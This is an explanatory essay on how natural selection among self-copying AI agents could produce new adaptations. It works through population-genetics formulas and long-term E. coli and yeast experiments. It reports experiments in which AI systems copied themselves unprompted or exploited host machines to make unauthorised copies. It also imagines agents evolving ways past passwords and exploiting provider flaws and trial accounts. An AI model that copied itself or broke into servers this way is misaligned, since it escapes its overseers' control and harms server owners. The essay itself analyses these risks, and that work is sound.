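# How quickly selection among copying AI agents could produce new adaptations

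## What does it take for copying AI agents to evolve?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, calling other software and reading the results. A *copying agent* makes further working copies of itself, or causes another system to make them. Each copy includes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) and the agent's instructions and supporting code. Such agents already exist. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly prompted to, and others in which language models exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies. They add that none of this is yet a result of evolution. Copying alone only increases the number of agents. In evolution by natural selection, the population also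 changes, because inherited differences that help their carriers reproduce become more common from one generation to the next.

Suppose that a thousand identical agents run on rented servers and each copies itself once a day. One day, a line of instructions changes in a single copy, so that it tries again after a failed attempt to copy itself, while the others give up. The change may disappear when that server shuts down, or it may spread until almost every agent has it. It may also be the first of several changes that together give the agents an ability none of the original thousand had. Biologists already have most of the vocabulary needed to describe how quickly such changes accumulate.

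### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

In 1978, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ from one another, offspring tend to inherit those differences, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. He had worded the conditions slightly differently in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* includes both versions.

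The thousand agents stop evolving if any one of these is missing. If the agents are all identical, those that happen to run on faster servers will still leave more copies, but the next thousand will be the same as the last. If one agent differs but its copies start again from the original files, they don't inherit its advantage. And if a difference is copied faithfully but doesn't affect how many copies an agent leaves, the share of agents that have it changes only by chance.

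Meeting each condition separately may not be enough for a population to evolve. The philosopher Samir Okasha pointed out that parents with a trait can have more offspring, and offspring can tend to resemble their parents, without the population changing, because the parents with many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. This could easily happen with AI agents. For example, a file of useful notes might help an agent copy itself, but the fastest copiers might save time by leaving the file out of their copies. Agents with notes would then make more copies than the rest, and some copies would inherit the notes, yet the notes might never become more common.

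Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued early on that AI agents satisfy all three conditions because they differ in their algorithms, data and computing resources, new agents retain much from earlier ones, and more accurate or cheaper agents displace others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that the conditions can hold but regard them as a bare minimum, which a population can satisfy strongly or hardly at all. They think most computer viruses satisfy the conditions only weakly because, although some spread much further than others, most have no source of mutations.

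### What a copy inherits

An organism inherits mostly DNA, but an AI agent has several things to pass on. The largest is the model's weights. It can also pass on its system prompt (the standing instructions the model reads before any task), its memory files (notes the agent has written for itself), the tools it can call, and the code that feeds the model its input and carries out its commands. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) argues that regulators should look at all of these, not only the model, when they ask whether an AI system can evolve.

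Agents with memory files differ from most organisms because their copies can inherit acquired characteristics. Two agents with the same weights and different histories soon hold different notes, and copying one extra file passes on what the parent learned. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck proposed this kind of inheritance for living things. Biologists have rejected it as a general theory, though Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, lists special cases, such as bacteria that store fragments of viral DNA and so pass on immunity. Learning that stays inside a single agent is not inherited. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, accordingly treats the training of one model as development, comparable to an animal's growth, and reserves evolution for whole trained models that leave successors.

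The weights pose the opposite problem, because computers copy them too accurately. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares five ways a language model could reproduce. The simplest is to copy the weight file, and because this is easy and exact, Hintze concludes that it yields replication without evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that a few errors remain when a cell copies its DNA, even after proofreading and repair, up to about one in ten billion base pairs per generation in organisms with complex cells. A computer can compare a copied file with the original and repeat the transfer until the two match. The copies are then identical, so selection has no differences to act on, however many copies there are.

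This conclusion holds only for agents that descend from one ancestor and differ in nothing but their weights. If the founders differ, exact copying preserves the differences, and the descendants of the more prolific founders take over. An agent with perfectly copied weights can also have a changed prompt, a longer memory or a rewritten tool. Language models can also reproduce in ways that introduce errors into what they pass on. In one of Hintze's small models, "ever" turned into "evs." in an inactive comment, and all 20 of that model's offspring carried the misspelling.

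### Putting numbers on the example

Suppose the servers have room for only the thousand agents, so that an ordinary agent leaves on average one copy that goes on to copy itself. Suppose also that the *generation time*, the average time from the creation of a copy to the creation of its own copies, is one day. A *mutation* is any inherited difference between a copy and its parent, whether an error or a deliberate edit. If one copy in a thousand carries a mutation that raises reproductive success, the *beneficial mutation rate*, written U_b, is 0.001. The agents make a thousand copies a day, so about one beneficial mutant appears each day.

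The *selection coefficient*, s, is a variant's proportional advantage per generation. If the agent that retries its failed copies leaves 1.1 successors where the others leave 1, s is 0.1, or 10 per cent. Microbiologists measure s by growing a variant and its ancestor together and counting both at the start and the end. They then take the natural logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of variant to ancestor has changed, and divide it by the number of generations (McDonald 2019, *Microbial Experimental Evolution*). If two kinds of agent start in equal numbers and one outnumbers the other two to one after seven generations, s is ln 2 / 7, or about 0.1.

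With s = 0.1, the ratio of mutants to ordinary agents grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. If one agent in a thousand starts as a mutant, its descendants will make up half the population after about 72 generations and 99 per cent after about 120. Biologists call this spread of one carrier's mutation to nearly the whole population a *selective sweep*.

Chance also affects whether a beneficial mutation spreads. If the number of copies varies at random, an agent that leaves 1.1 on average still has about a one-in-three chance of leaving none, and most new beneficial mutations disappear this way in their first few generations. Chance matters more in small populations. McDonald's rule is that selection cannot act on an advantage smaller than about 1/N, where N is the population size. For a thousand agents, that threshold is about 0.001.

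Chance can matter more than the number of agents suggests, though. Suppose that only a hundred agents, whichever happened to find a free server, made all of the day's thousand copies. Chance would then matter about as much as it does among a hundred agents that are equally likely to be copied, and the smallest advantage that selection could act on would rise to 0.01. The *effective population size* is the size of that idealised population, here about 100, and it is usually smaller than the number of individuals. McDonald advises experimenters who want to limit the effects of chance to keep at least 1,000 to 10,000 cells in a culture, so even the full thousand agents are a small population by a microbiologist's standards.

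In the example, a new beneficial mutant appears daily but a sweep takes four months, so several will be spreading at once. Agents that copy only themselves cannot combine mutations that arose in different lineages, and the carriers compete for the same servers. This *clonal interference* slows adaptation by an amount that depends jointly on population size, U_b and s. Agents that exchange files would partly avoid it.

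### Sorting, improvement and novel adaptation

People say that a population "has adapted" when very different things have happened to it, and the times involved differ by orders of magnitude.

*Sorting* is a change in how common existing variants are. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published an experiment on *E. coli*, a gut bacterium, and viruses that kill it. They showed, in Lenski's account, that resistant mutants could be present before the bacteria ever met the virus. The virus only removed the mutants' competitors, which can take a single exposure. Suppose that a cloud company starts closing accounts that send too many requests a minute, and that thirty of a thousand agents already have an instruction to pause between requests. If the survivors double in number each day, they refill the servers in five or six days, but the population gains no new abilities, because sorting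 cannot produce a behaviour that no agent already has. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model Darwinian evolution as this kind of sorting, in which inherited behaviours stay fixed and only their shares change. They prove that adaptation can then take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour is rare enough at the start.

*Improvement* is an inherited increase in something the ancestor could already do. Lenski has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* growing on a little glucose since 1988. The ancestor already lived on glucose, and over 50,000 generations a typical population's fitness rose by about 70 per cent, with the largest steps in the first 2,000 or so. The AI counterpart is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025. Its coding agents rewrite their own code and take programming tests, and those that do well serve as parents for later versions. The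 first agent could already fix some software bugs, and later ones fix more.

A *novel adaptation* is an inherited ability that the ancestor lacked and that raises reproductive success. Lenski's flasks have always contained citrate, which *E. coli* cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one of the twelve populations began to grow on it, and none of the others had done so by 66,000 generations. Each population had produced billions of mutations, but the ability required a rearrangement of DNA that switched on a transporter protein, and efficient growth required certain other mutations as well. An equivalent in AI agents would be a population whose founders could not get onto a machine without a password and whose descendants could, because of inherited changes in their code. Models that can already break into servers because of their training are not an example,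 however well they copy themselves afterwards.

This line is harder to draw for language models than for bacteria. A model may have skills that it never uses under its usual instructions, and it is unclear whether a changed prompt that brings out such a skill creates a new ability. Dalla Riva proves that no prompt can make a model with fixed weights distinguish two situations that its weights treat identically in every context, so prompt changes can only draw on what is already there. But the citrate-eating bacteria also switched on a protein for which they already had the gene, and biologists count the result as new. The sensible test is what the ancestor could do when it ran with its own prompt and tools. By that test, some novel adaptations in agents might need only one edit, and others a long series.

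### Selection by people and selection unaided

Lewontin's conditions don't specify what determines which agents leave copies. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders, who choose which animals reproduce, then turned to nature, where nobody chooses. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes researchers evolving software in both ways. Engineers usually write a fitness function, which automatically scores programs to determine which ones reproduce. Others study *digital organisms*, programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a virtual machine, where those that copy themselves successfully remain.

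*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls these the "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios for AI. Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated AI from AI that has "gone feral" by whether people control its reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario because its designers picked the tests that determine which agents become parents. Tierra, an early world of digital organisms competing for memory and processor time, is an ecosystem, though a confined one. Whether a market with thousands of developers and users is a breeder or an ecosystem scenario is disputed.

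If a breeder keeps only the best of a thousand agents and refills every server with its copies, that agent's variant takes over in one generation. Unaided, the same sweep takes about 120 generations at s = 0.1. A breeder can also stop selecting, and can select only for what somebody thought to measure. Without a breeder, agents are selected only for how much they copy, so an ability that no one wanted or tested for can spread if it produces more copies.

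Separately, mutations can be blind or directed. *Blind variation*, such as copying errors, arises regardless of whether it helps. *Directed variation* comes from a person or model with some idea of what might help. Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection can work on either, and that foresight allows much larger steps. The two distinctions can combine in any way. For example, an agent that nobody controls could still edit its own code intelligently before each copy.

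### From generations to days

Lo and Zhao measure AI evolution in generations, as biologists do, because selection acts once per round of reproduction. To convert their figures into days, planners also need to know how long a generation takes. The sweep of 120 generations takes four months if agents copy once a day and five days if they copy once an hour. Lenski's bacteria go through about 6.7 generations a day, so 31,000 generations took them nearly 13 years. The same number would take agents three and a half years at one generation an hour and about 85 years at one a day, though there is no reason to expect that agents would need that particular number.

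Generation time can itself evolve. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a counterexample to Lewontin's conditions in which two variants leave the same number of offspring, but one reproduces twice as fast. If every agent makes two copies and then stops, an agent that needs a day to do this has two descendants after one day, and an agent that needs half a day has four. Neither has an advantage per generation, but the faster one soon fills the servers, and the population then goes through generations twice as fast.

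## What determines how fast a population adapts?

A beneficial mutation has to arise, escape early extinction and then spread. Population genetics has a formula for how many generations each stage takes. The formulas use the population size N, the beneficial mutation rate U_b and the selection coefficient s, all from the thousand-agent example.

### From one mutant to a sweep

Most new beneficial mutations disappear by chance within a few generations, even those with a 10 per cent advantage, like the retry instruction. *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* (Desai and Fisher, 2007) models a population of constant size N in which the advantage s is well above 1/N and well below 1. In this model, a new beneficial mutant has a probability of about s, here one in ten, of founding a lasting lineage. Once the lineage has about 1/s members, here ten,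 it is fairly safe because selection outweighs chance. Desai and Fisher then say that the mutation has *established*.

The population produces N × U_b beneficial mutants per generation, and a fraction s of them establish. The average wait for a successful mutant is therefore

1/(N U_b s) generations.

For a thousand agents with U_b = 0.001 and s = 0.1, that is ten generations.

The exact chance of establishing depends on how individuals reproduce. In Desai and Fisher's model, each individual lives for a random length of time and can copy itself at any moment. In the Wright–Fisher model, the textbook standard, each generation is replaced all at once, and the chance is about 2s. For cells that divide in two, it is closer to 2.8s. These higher chances shorten the ten generations to five and to fewer than four, respectively. Desai and Fisher's model is probably the closest match for an agent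 that copies itself at irregular intervals until somebody shuts it down, but the choice of model changes the result by less than a factor of three.

Once the mutation has established, its lineage needs about

ln(Ns)/s generations

to become a large part of the population, and about twice as long to replace nearly everyone. For the retrying agent these times are 46 and 92 generations. The simpler calculation, in which one mutant in a thousand grows at its average rate from the start, gave 72 and 120. It is too slow because it ignores which mutants survive. Those that escape early extinction are mostly those that happened to multiply quickly at the beginning, so their lineages end up as large as if they had started with 1/s copies and not one.

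If beneficial mutations are rare, each sweep finishes long before the next one starts. With U_b = 0.00001, a successful mutant would take 1,000 generations to appear among the thousand agents, and then only 46 to become common. The speed of adaptation, v, is the average gain in the population's growth rate per generation, and in this case v = N U_b s². Doubling the number of agents or the rate of beneficial mutations doubles v. Doubling s quadruples it, because twice as many mutants establish and each brings twice the gain.

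### Many mutations at once

This proportionality holds only when N × U_b is much smaller than 1/ln(Ns). In the original example, with U_b = 0.001, a successful mutant appears every ten generations but takes 46 generations to become common, so several lineages compete at once and most of their mutations are lost.

A mutation can lose to a stronger one, or to an equally strong one that arose in a better lineage. Desai and Fisher use the term clonal interference only for the first case. As an example of the second, suppose the retry instruction appears in an ordinary agent, while an equally useful edit appears in an agent that already has another improvement. The second lineage wins because it has two advantages instead of one. Desai and Fisher argue that any population large enough for stronger mutations to displace weaker ones will also routinely produce such double mutants, so a theory that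 leaves them out is inconsistent.

To find the speed, they assume that every beneficial mutation has the same s and count how many each individual carries. Most of the population has close to the average number, while a few individuals at the front have q more than average, and so grow faster than average by qs. The front moves forward when one of its few members mutates again and the new lineage establishes, which takes about ln(s/U_b)/((q − 1)s) generations. The average moves forward as the descendants of the front-runners displace everyone else. If the front pulls away, q rises, the front-runners displace the others faster, and the average catches up. The two speeds match when q is about 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U_b), which gives

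v = s² [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U_b)] / [ln(s/U_b)]².

The formula applies only when Ns and s/U_b are both large. The analysis behind it holds for q above 2, so the population must produce more than about one beneficial mutant per generation. Desai and Fisher compared the formula with simulations of individual births, deaths and mutations and found good agreement, though the theory gave speeds that were slightly too low.

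Population size now appears only inside a logarithm. With s = 0.02 and U_b = 0.00001, a population of 10 million gains about 0.012 per cent in fitness per generation, and one of a billion gains about 0.018 per cent. A hundred times as many individuals therefore adapt only about 1.5 times as fast. The rule for rare mutations predicts a gain of 4 per cent per generation for the smaller population, which is more than 300 times too high. The extra individuals help little because nearly all of them have close to average fitness, so even a good new mutation among them belongs to a lineage that fitter ones are already displacing.

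The other two quantities matter more, as the same formula shows:

| Population size | U_b | s | Gain per generation | Speed relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.012% | 1 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.018% | 1.5 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.027% | 2.3 |
| 10 million | 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.041% | 3.5 |

Doubling the benefit of each mutation speeds up adaptation more than multiplying the population by a hundred. Once a population of AI agents is large, its size alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will improve. Estimating that speed also requires knowing how much a typical useful change helps.

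The thousand agents are on the border between the two cases, since they produce exactly one beneficial mutant per generation. Desai and Fisher's analysis of intermediate populations implies that such a population gains a 10 per cent improvement about every 50 generations, not every ten. At one copy a day, that would be about 50 days.

A population of identical copies also adapts more slowly at first than the formula suggests, because its lead q has to build up one mutation at a time. Until it does, new mutations take longer to establish at the front. Desai and Fisher find that this phase lasts longer than a population at full speed takes to accumulate q mutations. For the 10 million individuals in the first row, the phase lasts more than 550 generations. Agents that all descend from one release of one program would start this way.

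### Exchanging mutations between lineages

Sex lets organisms combine mutations that arose in different individuals, and biologists have suggested since the 1930s that this is why it evolved. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested the idea in *E. coli*, which normally reproduces by dividing. Some of the bacteria carried a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, that can transfer pieces of one cell's chromosome into another. The control bacteria carried the same plasmid without a gene needed for the transfer. Cooper grew eight populations of each kind at a normal mutation rate and eight of each at a rate about 30 times higher, all for 1,000 generations.

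At the high mutation rate, fitness rose by about 43 per cent in the populations that exchanged DNA and by 32 per cent in those that did not. At the normal rate, the gains were 32 and 29 per cent. Exchange added about 11 percentage points when many mutations were competing and about 3 when few were. The threefold effect in the paper's summary refers to this difference in benefit, not to the bacteria evolving three times as fast. In the populations that did not exchange DNA, 30 times as many mutations raised the gain only from 29 to 32 per cent, which illustrates the logarithm in Desai and Fisher's formula.

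Cooper then followed one beneficial mutation, in a gene called *spoT*, that appeared in six of the high-mutation populations. Once detected, the mutation took an average of 300 generations to take over the four populations with exchange and 900 to take over the two without. Only six populations were compared, and the difference fell just short of significance in one of two statistical tests. Cooper also investigated why the mutation spread slowly in the two populations without exchange. Its carriers were at first 3.4 and 4.6 per cent fitter than their contemporaries, but later became 2.6 and 0.1 per cent less fit. They had lost no fitness relative to the original ancestor, so their competitors must have acquired beneficial mutations of their own.

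Agents could exchange changes much more freely than bacteria do. One agent could publish a rewritten tool in a shared folder, and thousands of unrelated agents could adopt it the same day. The tool would help them only if it also worked with their prompts and supporting code. Similarly, Cooper writes that genetic recombination may bring little advantage if a mutation is useful only alongside the others it arose with.

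Even unlimited exchange of genes does not make the speed of adaptation proportional to the supply of mutations again. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* (Weissman and Barton, 2012) considers a population in which every individual draws each of its genes independently from a common pool. No organism reproduces this way, though some evolutionary algorithms do. When sweeps are so frequent that they account for most of the differences in reproductive success, the speed again grows only logarithmically with the supply of mutations, because a new mutation still starts in a single individual, and whether that individual leaves descendants depends on all its other genes.

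Real chromosomes impose a stricter limit, because neighbouring genes tend to stay together. Weissman and Barton estimate that each centimorgan, a stretch of chromosome that recombination splits in about 1 per cent of offspring, can have at most about one sweep per 200 generations. In their simulations, populations could exceed this rate only slightly. Files that agents can copy separately are more like the common pool than a chromosome.

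### When the first step brings no benefit

So far each mutation has been useful on its own. Suppose instead that moving to a new type of server takes two changes to an agent's code, one that saves a settings file and one that reads it. An agent with only the first change saves a file that nothing uses, so selection does not favour it. Biologists call this a fitness plateau, or a *fitness valley* if the first change is harmful. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) lists the citrate-eating *E. coli* among the likely examples.

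A single individual could acquire both mutations in one generation, but this is very unlikely. Much more often, the first mutation drifts at low numbers for a while, and then one of its carriers acquires the second. The first mutation is useless alone, so most lineages that carry it die out within a few generations. About one in T survives for T generations, and by then it has about T members. Over its lifetime it therefore makes about T² copies, each of which might acquire the second mutation. If μ₁ is the chance of that mutation per copy and s is the advantage of having both, the lineage is likely to succeed once T² μ₁ s reaches about 1. Most successes therefore come from the rare lineages that last for about 1/√(μ₁s) generations, and a new first mutation has a probability of about √(μ₁s) of starting one.

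If the first mutation arises at rate μ₀ per copy, the expected wait is

1/(N μ₀ √(μ₁s)) generations.

Suppose there are 100,000 agents, each of the two changes has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per copy, and the pair gives a 10 per cent advantage. The wait for the pair is about 32,000 generations, whereas a single mutation with the same rate and advantage would take about 100 generations to establish. Needing a second change thus makes the adaptation about 300 times slower, far less than the factor of a million one might expect from multiplying the two chances.

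The formula requires the first change to be close to harmless. In this example, a fitness disadvantage well below 0.06 per cent makes no difference, but one of 1 per cent raises the wait from 32,000 generations to a million. The population must also be much larger than 1/√(μ₁s), here about 3,200, so that a lineage with the first mutation can grow large enough to produce the second while it is still a small minority. In a smaller population, the first mutation usually has to spread to every agent by chance before the second appears. The wait is then about 1/μ₀, or a million generations, whether there are 500 agents or 1,000.

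Finally, the population must produce much less than one first mutation per generation. If it produces more, many lineages with that mutation coexist and the wait becomes √(π/(2Nμ₀μ₁s)), or about 400 generations for 100 million agents. Weissman and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each set of values. Their predictions closely matched the simulations except near the border between the last two cases, where they were accurate only to within about 30 per cent.

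Population size therefore matters much more for adaptations of this kind than for ordinary improvement. Going from 100,000 agents to 100 million cuts the wait for the two-step change about eightyfold. Large populations can also complete longer sequences of changes. With the same numbers, a third neutral step would make success only about 18 times rarer if the population is well above 56,000. If novel adaptations in AI agents typically need several changes that are useless on their own, the number of agents could determine whether such adaptations appear within a given period.

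A population may, however, evolve a simple adaptation that keeps it from reaching a better one. Ochs and Desai (2015), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, simulated populations that could acquire either a mutation that helps at once or a better two-step adaptation that is incompatible with it. Once the simple mutation has spread, the population can no longer reach the better adaptation. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to acquire the simple mutation. In small populations, the first of the two steps can still take over by chance, even though it is useless on its own. Very large populations often produce both steps before the simple mutation has finished spreading. Making a small population of agents larger could therefore at first make it less likely to find the better solution.

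### Too much mutation

More mutations speed up adaptation only if most copies still work. Suppose the best variant makes 1.1 copies for every one made by a damaged version of it, but one in five of its copies is damaged. It then makes, on average, only 0.88 intact copies for every copy a damaged version makes, so it becomes rarer even though it is better at copying than anything else in the population. The mutation rate at which this begins is called the *error threshold*, a term from an early model of evolution. It depends on the size of the variant's advantage and how harmful the mutations are.

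Desai and Fisher found that, below that point, harmful mutations that reduce fitness by more than s hardly change the speed of adaptation, because they hold back the fittest individuals and the rest of the population about equally. Mutations that reduce fitness by less than s are harder to get rid of, and they can spread with a beneficial mutation in the same lineage and cancel part of its advantage.

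In *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations* (2011), Jiang, Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 individuals with both harmful and beneficial mutations. Moderately harmful mutations did the most damage, since selection quickly removes the worst ones and the mildest ones make little difference. In one set of runs, each individual had on average 0.1 harmful mutations per generation, and beneficial ones were 5,000 times rarer. When both kinds had an average effect of 2 per cent, fitness slowly fell through *Muller's ratchet*, a process in which the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations occasionally die out by chance, and without recombination the population rarely gets them back.

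In bacteria too, a higher mutation rate speeds adaptation only up to a point. Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli*, built four strains whose mutation rates spanned a more than hundredfold range and let eight populations of each evolve for about 3,000 generations. Average fitness gains, on their growth-rate scale, were 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 0.6 from the lowest mutation rate to the highest. The strain with the largest gain started out much less fit than the others, so it may have had more room to improve. The highest rate, about 0.036 mutations per genome per generation, was enough to reverse early gains in most of the populations that ended with low fitness. Populations that started at that rate also evolved much lower mutation rates during the experiment.

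Copying agents can avoid this limit in ways that bacteria can't. They can copy their weights exactly and restrict changes to a prompt or a few files. They can also keep an old version and return to it when a new one fails, which would reverse Muller's ratchet. But one bad edit can still end the lineage of an agent that rewrites its own copying code without testing the result.

### Assumptions that may not hold for AI agents

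Biologists derived these formulas for small, independent improvements in populations of roughly constant size. Mutations in bacteria usually change fitness by a few per cent, but a change to an agent's code could double the number of copies it makes (s = 1). Under the rule that a mutant establishes with probability s, this mutant would be certain to establish, whereas Desai and Fisher's full model gives a probability of one half. If it does establish, it can reach half of a population of a million in about 20 generations. Their formula for competing mutations becomes unreliable at much smaller values of s, because it is valid only when the total advantage of the front-runners is small. For a million agents with s = 0.1 and U_b = 0.001, that advantage would be about 50 per cent.

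The supply of beneficial mutations may also be too large for the formula. If agents edit themselves with some skill, one copy in ten might carry a useful change, which would make U_b 0.1. If s is also 0.1, the logarithm in the denominator is zero and the predicted speed is infinite. The real speed would be finite, but we could not calculate it from this theory. A skilled edit can also make two changes at once, which avoids the wait for a first change that is useless on its own.

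The value of s can also change. An advantage from a flaw in a cloud provider's software ends when the provider fixes the flaw, and one from free trial accounts shrinks as more agents use them up. Desai and Fisher's model excludes both effects. It also assumes that mutations do not alter each other's value and that useful ones never run out. Boffi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *How microscopic epistasis and clonal interference shape the fitness trajectory*, simulated bacterial populations in which the effect of a gene could depend on other genes. The stronger these interactions were, the more slowly the populations approached their maximum fitness and the more mutations they needed to get there. Two edits to the same prompt can easily interact like this, so early gains in agents may be a poor guide to later ones.

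The models also assume a constant population size, whereas agents with access to unused servers could multiply for many generations without competing. If the number of successors varies randomly, averaging two for ordinary agents and 2.2 for a mutant, the mutant's lineage survives about 84 per cent of the time. In a population of constant size, a lineage with the same 10 per cent advantage would survive less than 20 per cent of the time. Growth therefore preserves many variants that would otherwise vanish, including useless ones that might later become the first half of a two-step adaptation.

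The formulas also treat genetically identical individuals as equally likely to succeed. Two identical agents may have very different prospects if one runs on a well-funded account and the other on a free trial, and their copies may inherit the account along with the code. The model in *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism* shows that such differences speed up the crossing of fitness valleys if they last for several generations, because they weaken selection against the harmful intermediate step. An agent with a damaging first change could survive on a well-funded account long enough to acquire the second change.

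## How fast do microbes adapt in the laboratory?

The formulas give times in generations, and their inputs are hard to estimate. Experiments on microbes can check the formulas, because microbes go through several generations a day, survive freezing, and can be grown in dozens of identical populations at once. The longest record comes from Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli*, which have been growing since 1988 and include the one that began to eat citrate.

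### Twelve flasks

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, describe the daily routine. Each population lives in 10 millilitres of liquid with a little glucose. Every 24 hours, a researcher moves one hundredth of the liquid into a fresh supply, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through about 6.6 generations a day. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can thaw them years later and let them compete with their descendants.

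The count reached 82,500 generations in November 2025 (Barrick 2025, *Return of the coli*). That took 34 years of growth, spread over nearly 38 years because the experiment paused for moves and the pandemic.

These populations are far larger than the thousand agents in the earlier example. *The Forever Experiment*, a memoir by a biologist who helped start the project, gives a density of about 50 million cells per millilitre at the end of each day. A full flask therefore holds about 500 million bacteria, of which 5 million go into the next flask. Biologists often estimate the effective size of a population that shrinks and regrows like this by multiplying the number transferred by the number of doublings between transfers, which here gives about 33 million.

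*Mutation Rate Inferred From Synonymous Substitutions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Wielgoss, Barrick and colleagues, 2011) estimated how often the bacteria mutate. The researchers sequenced 19 genomes from eight of the populations and counted only single-letter DNA changes that leave the resulting protein the same. Selection should have little effect on such changes, so they build up at the rate they arise. The estimate was 8.9 × 10⁻¹¹ mutations per letter per generation, with a margin of error of a little over half either way. For the whole genome of 4.6 million letters, that is 0.00041 mutations per generation, or one new single-letter mutation in about 2,400 cells.

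A flask that produces nearly 500 million new cells a day therefore produces about 200,000 single-letter mutations each day, although most of the cells carrying them are left behind at the next transfer. The genome has about 14 million possible single-letter changes, and each population generates that many mutations in a little over two months. These counts exclude larger changes, such as the duplication or loss of a stretch of DNA.

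### Quick gains, then slow ones

The researchers measure fitness in the same kind of competition used to measure s, but they report it as the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.1 means that the evolved bacteria grow 10 per cent faster than the ancestor. The corresponding selection coefficient is about 0.07 per generation, which is 10 per cent of the 0.69 that one doubling adds to the natural logarithm of a population's size.

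Lenski's group fitted a curve to the average fitness of the populations over the first 50,000 generations:

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950,

where t is the number of generations and w is fitness relative to the ancestor. The curve gives these values:

| Generations | Time at 6.6 generations a day | Fitness (ancestor = 1) | Gain per 1,000 generations since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75 days | 1.13 | 26 percentage points |
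| 2,000 | 10 months | 1.26 | 8.7 points |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 1.46 | 2.5 points |
| 60,000 | 25 years | 1.72 | 0.5 points |

More than a sixth of the bacteria's improvement over 25 years came in the first 75 days. Part of the improvement came from starting to grow sooner. The ancestor needed about an hour in fresh liquid before it started to grow, while the evolved bacteria start almost at once (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*).

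Lenski and colleagues name two causes of the slowdown. One is clonal interference, which eliminates many beneficial mutations throughout the experiment. The other is that a beneficial mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit, which makes the gains shrink over time. For example, a mutation that shortens the hour of waiting helps little once the wait is down to a few minutes.

Improvement that slows in this way could either stop at a ceiling or continue forever. Data from the first 50,000 generations did not fully settle which, because a curve with a ceiling at 1.70 also fitted them fairly well. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, however, the curve with a ceiling predicted a further gain of 1.3 per cent, while the curve without one predicted 3.9 per cent. To test these predictions, Lenski and 21 co-authors ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations.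 All nine had improved, by an average of 5.1 per cent, slightly more than even the curve without a ceiling predicted.

Bacteria kept in constant conditions can therefore keep improving for decades, but the later gains are tiny. If fitness keeps following the same curve, it will reach twice the ancestor's after about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers. Desai and Fisher's formula for competing mutations doesn't include this slowdown, so it fits the first year of this experiment better than the next thirty.

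### Yeast shows the same slowdown

One strain of one bacterium in one kind of liquid might be a special case, so Johnson, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues set up a similar experiment with baker's yeast, whose cells are much more like those of animals and plants (*Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations*, 2021). They started 270 populations in three environments and lost 65 to contamination, evaporation and pipetting errors. The yeast went through eight or ten generations a day, depending on the temperature, so 10,000 generations took about three years.

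Most of the 205 surviving yeast populations gained fitness rapidly for a few hundred generations and then more slowly. Strains that started out less fit tended to gain more. Some populations with two sets of chromosomes instead gained fitness slowly at first and then faster. Unlike in Lenski's flasks, no two yeast lineages settled into long-term coexistence. No yeast population evolved a greatly increased mutation rate either, whereas six of Lenski's twelve *E. coli* populations eventually did.

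New mutations kept spreading through the yeast populations at a steady pace while the gains in fitness shrank. Between 40 and 45 per cent of these mutations either left the protein unchanged or lay outside genes, and most of this group probably spread only because they were in the same cell as a useful mutation. Counting inherited changes is therefore a poor way to measure adaptation, and the same would be true of counting logged edits in a population of AI agents.

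A few of the 205 yeast populations made a sudden jump in fitness and stayed ahead of the others. Their ancestor's gene for making adenine, a building block of DNA, was broken by a stop signal in the middle, and in these populations a mutation had removed it. This is about as easy as a gain of function can be, since one small change repairs an otherwise intact gene, yet most of the populations still lacked the repair after 10,000 generations.

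### The bacteria that began to eat citrate

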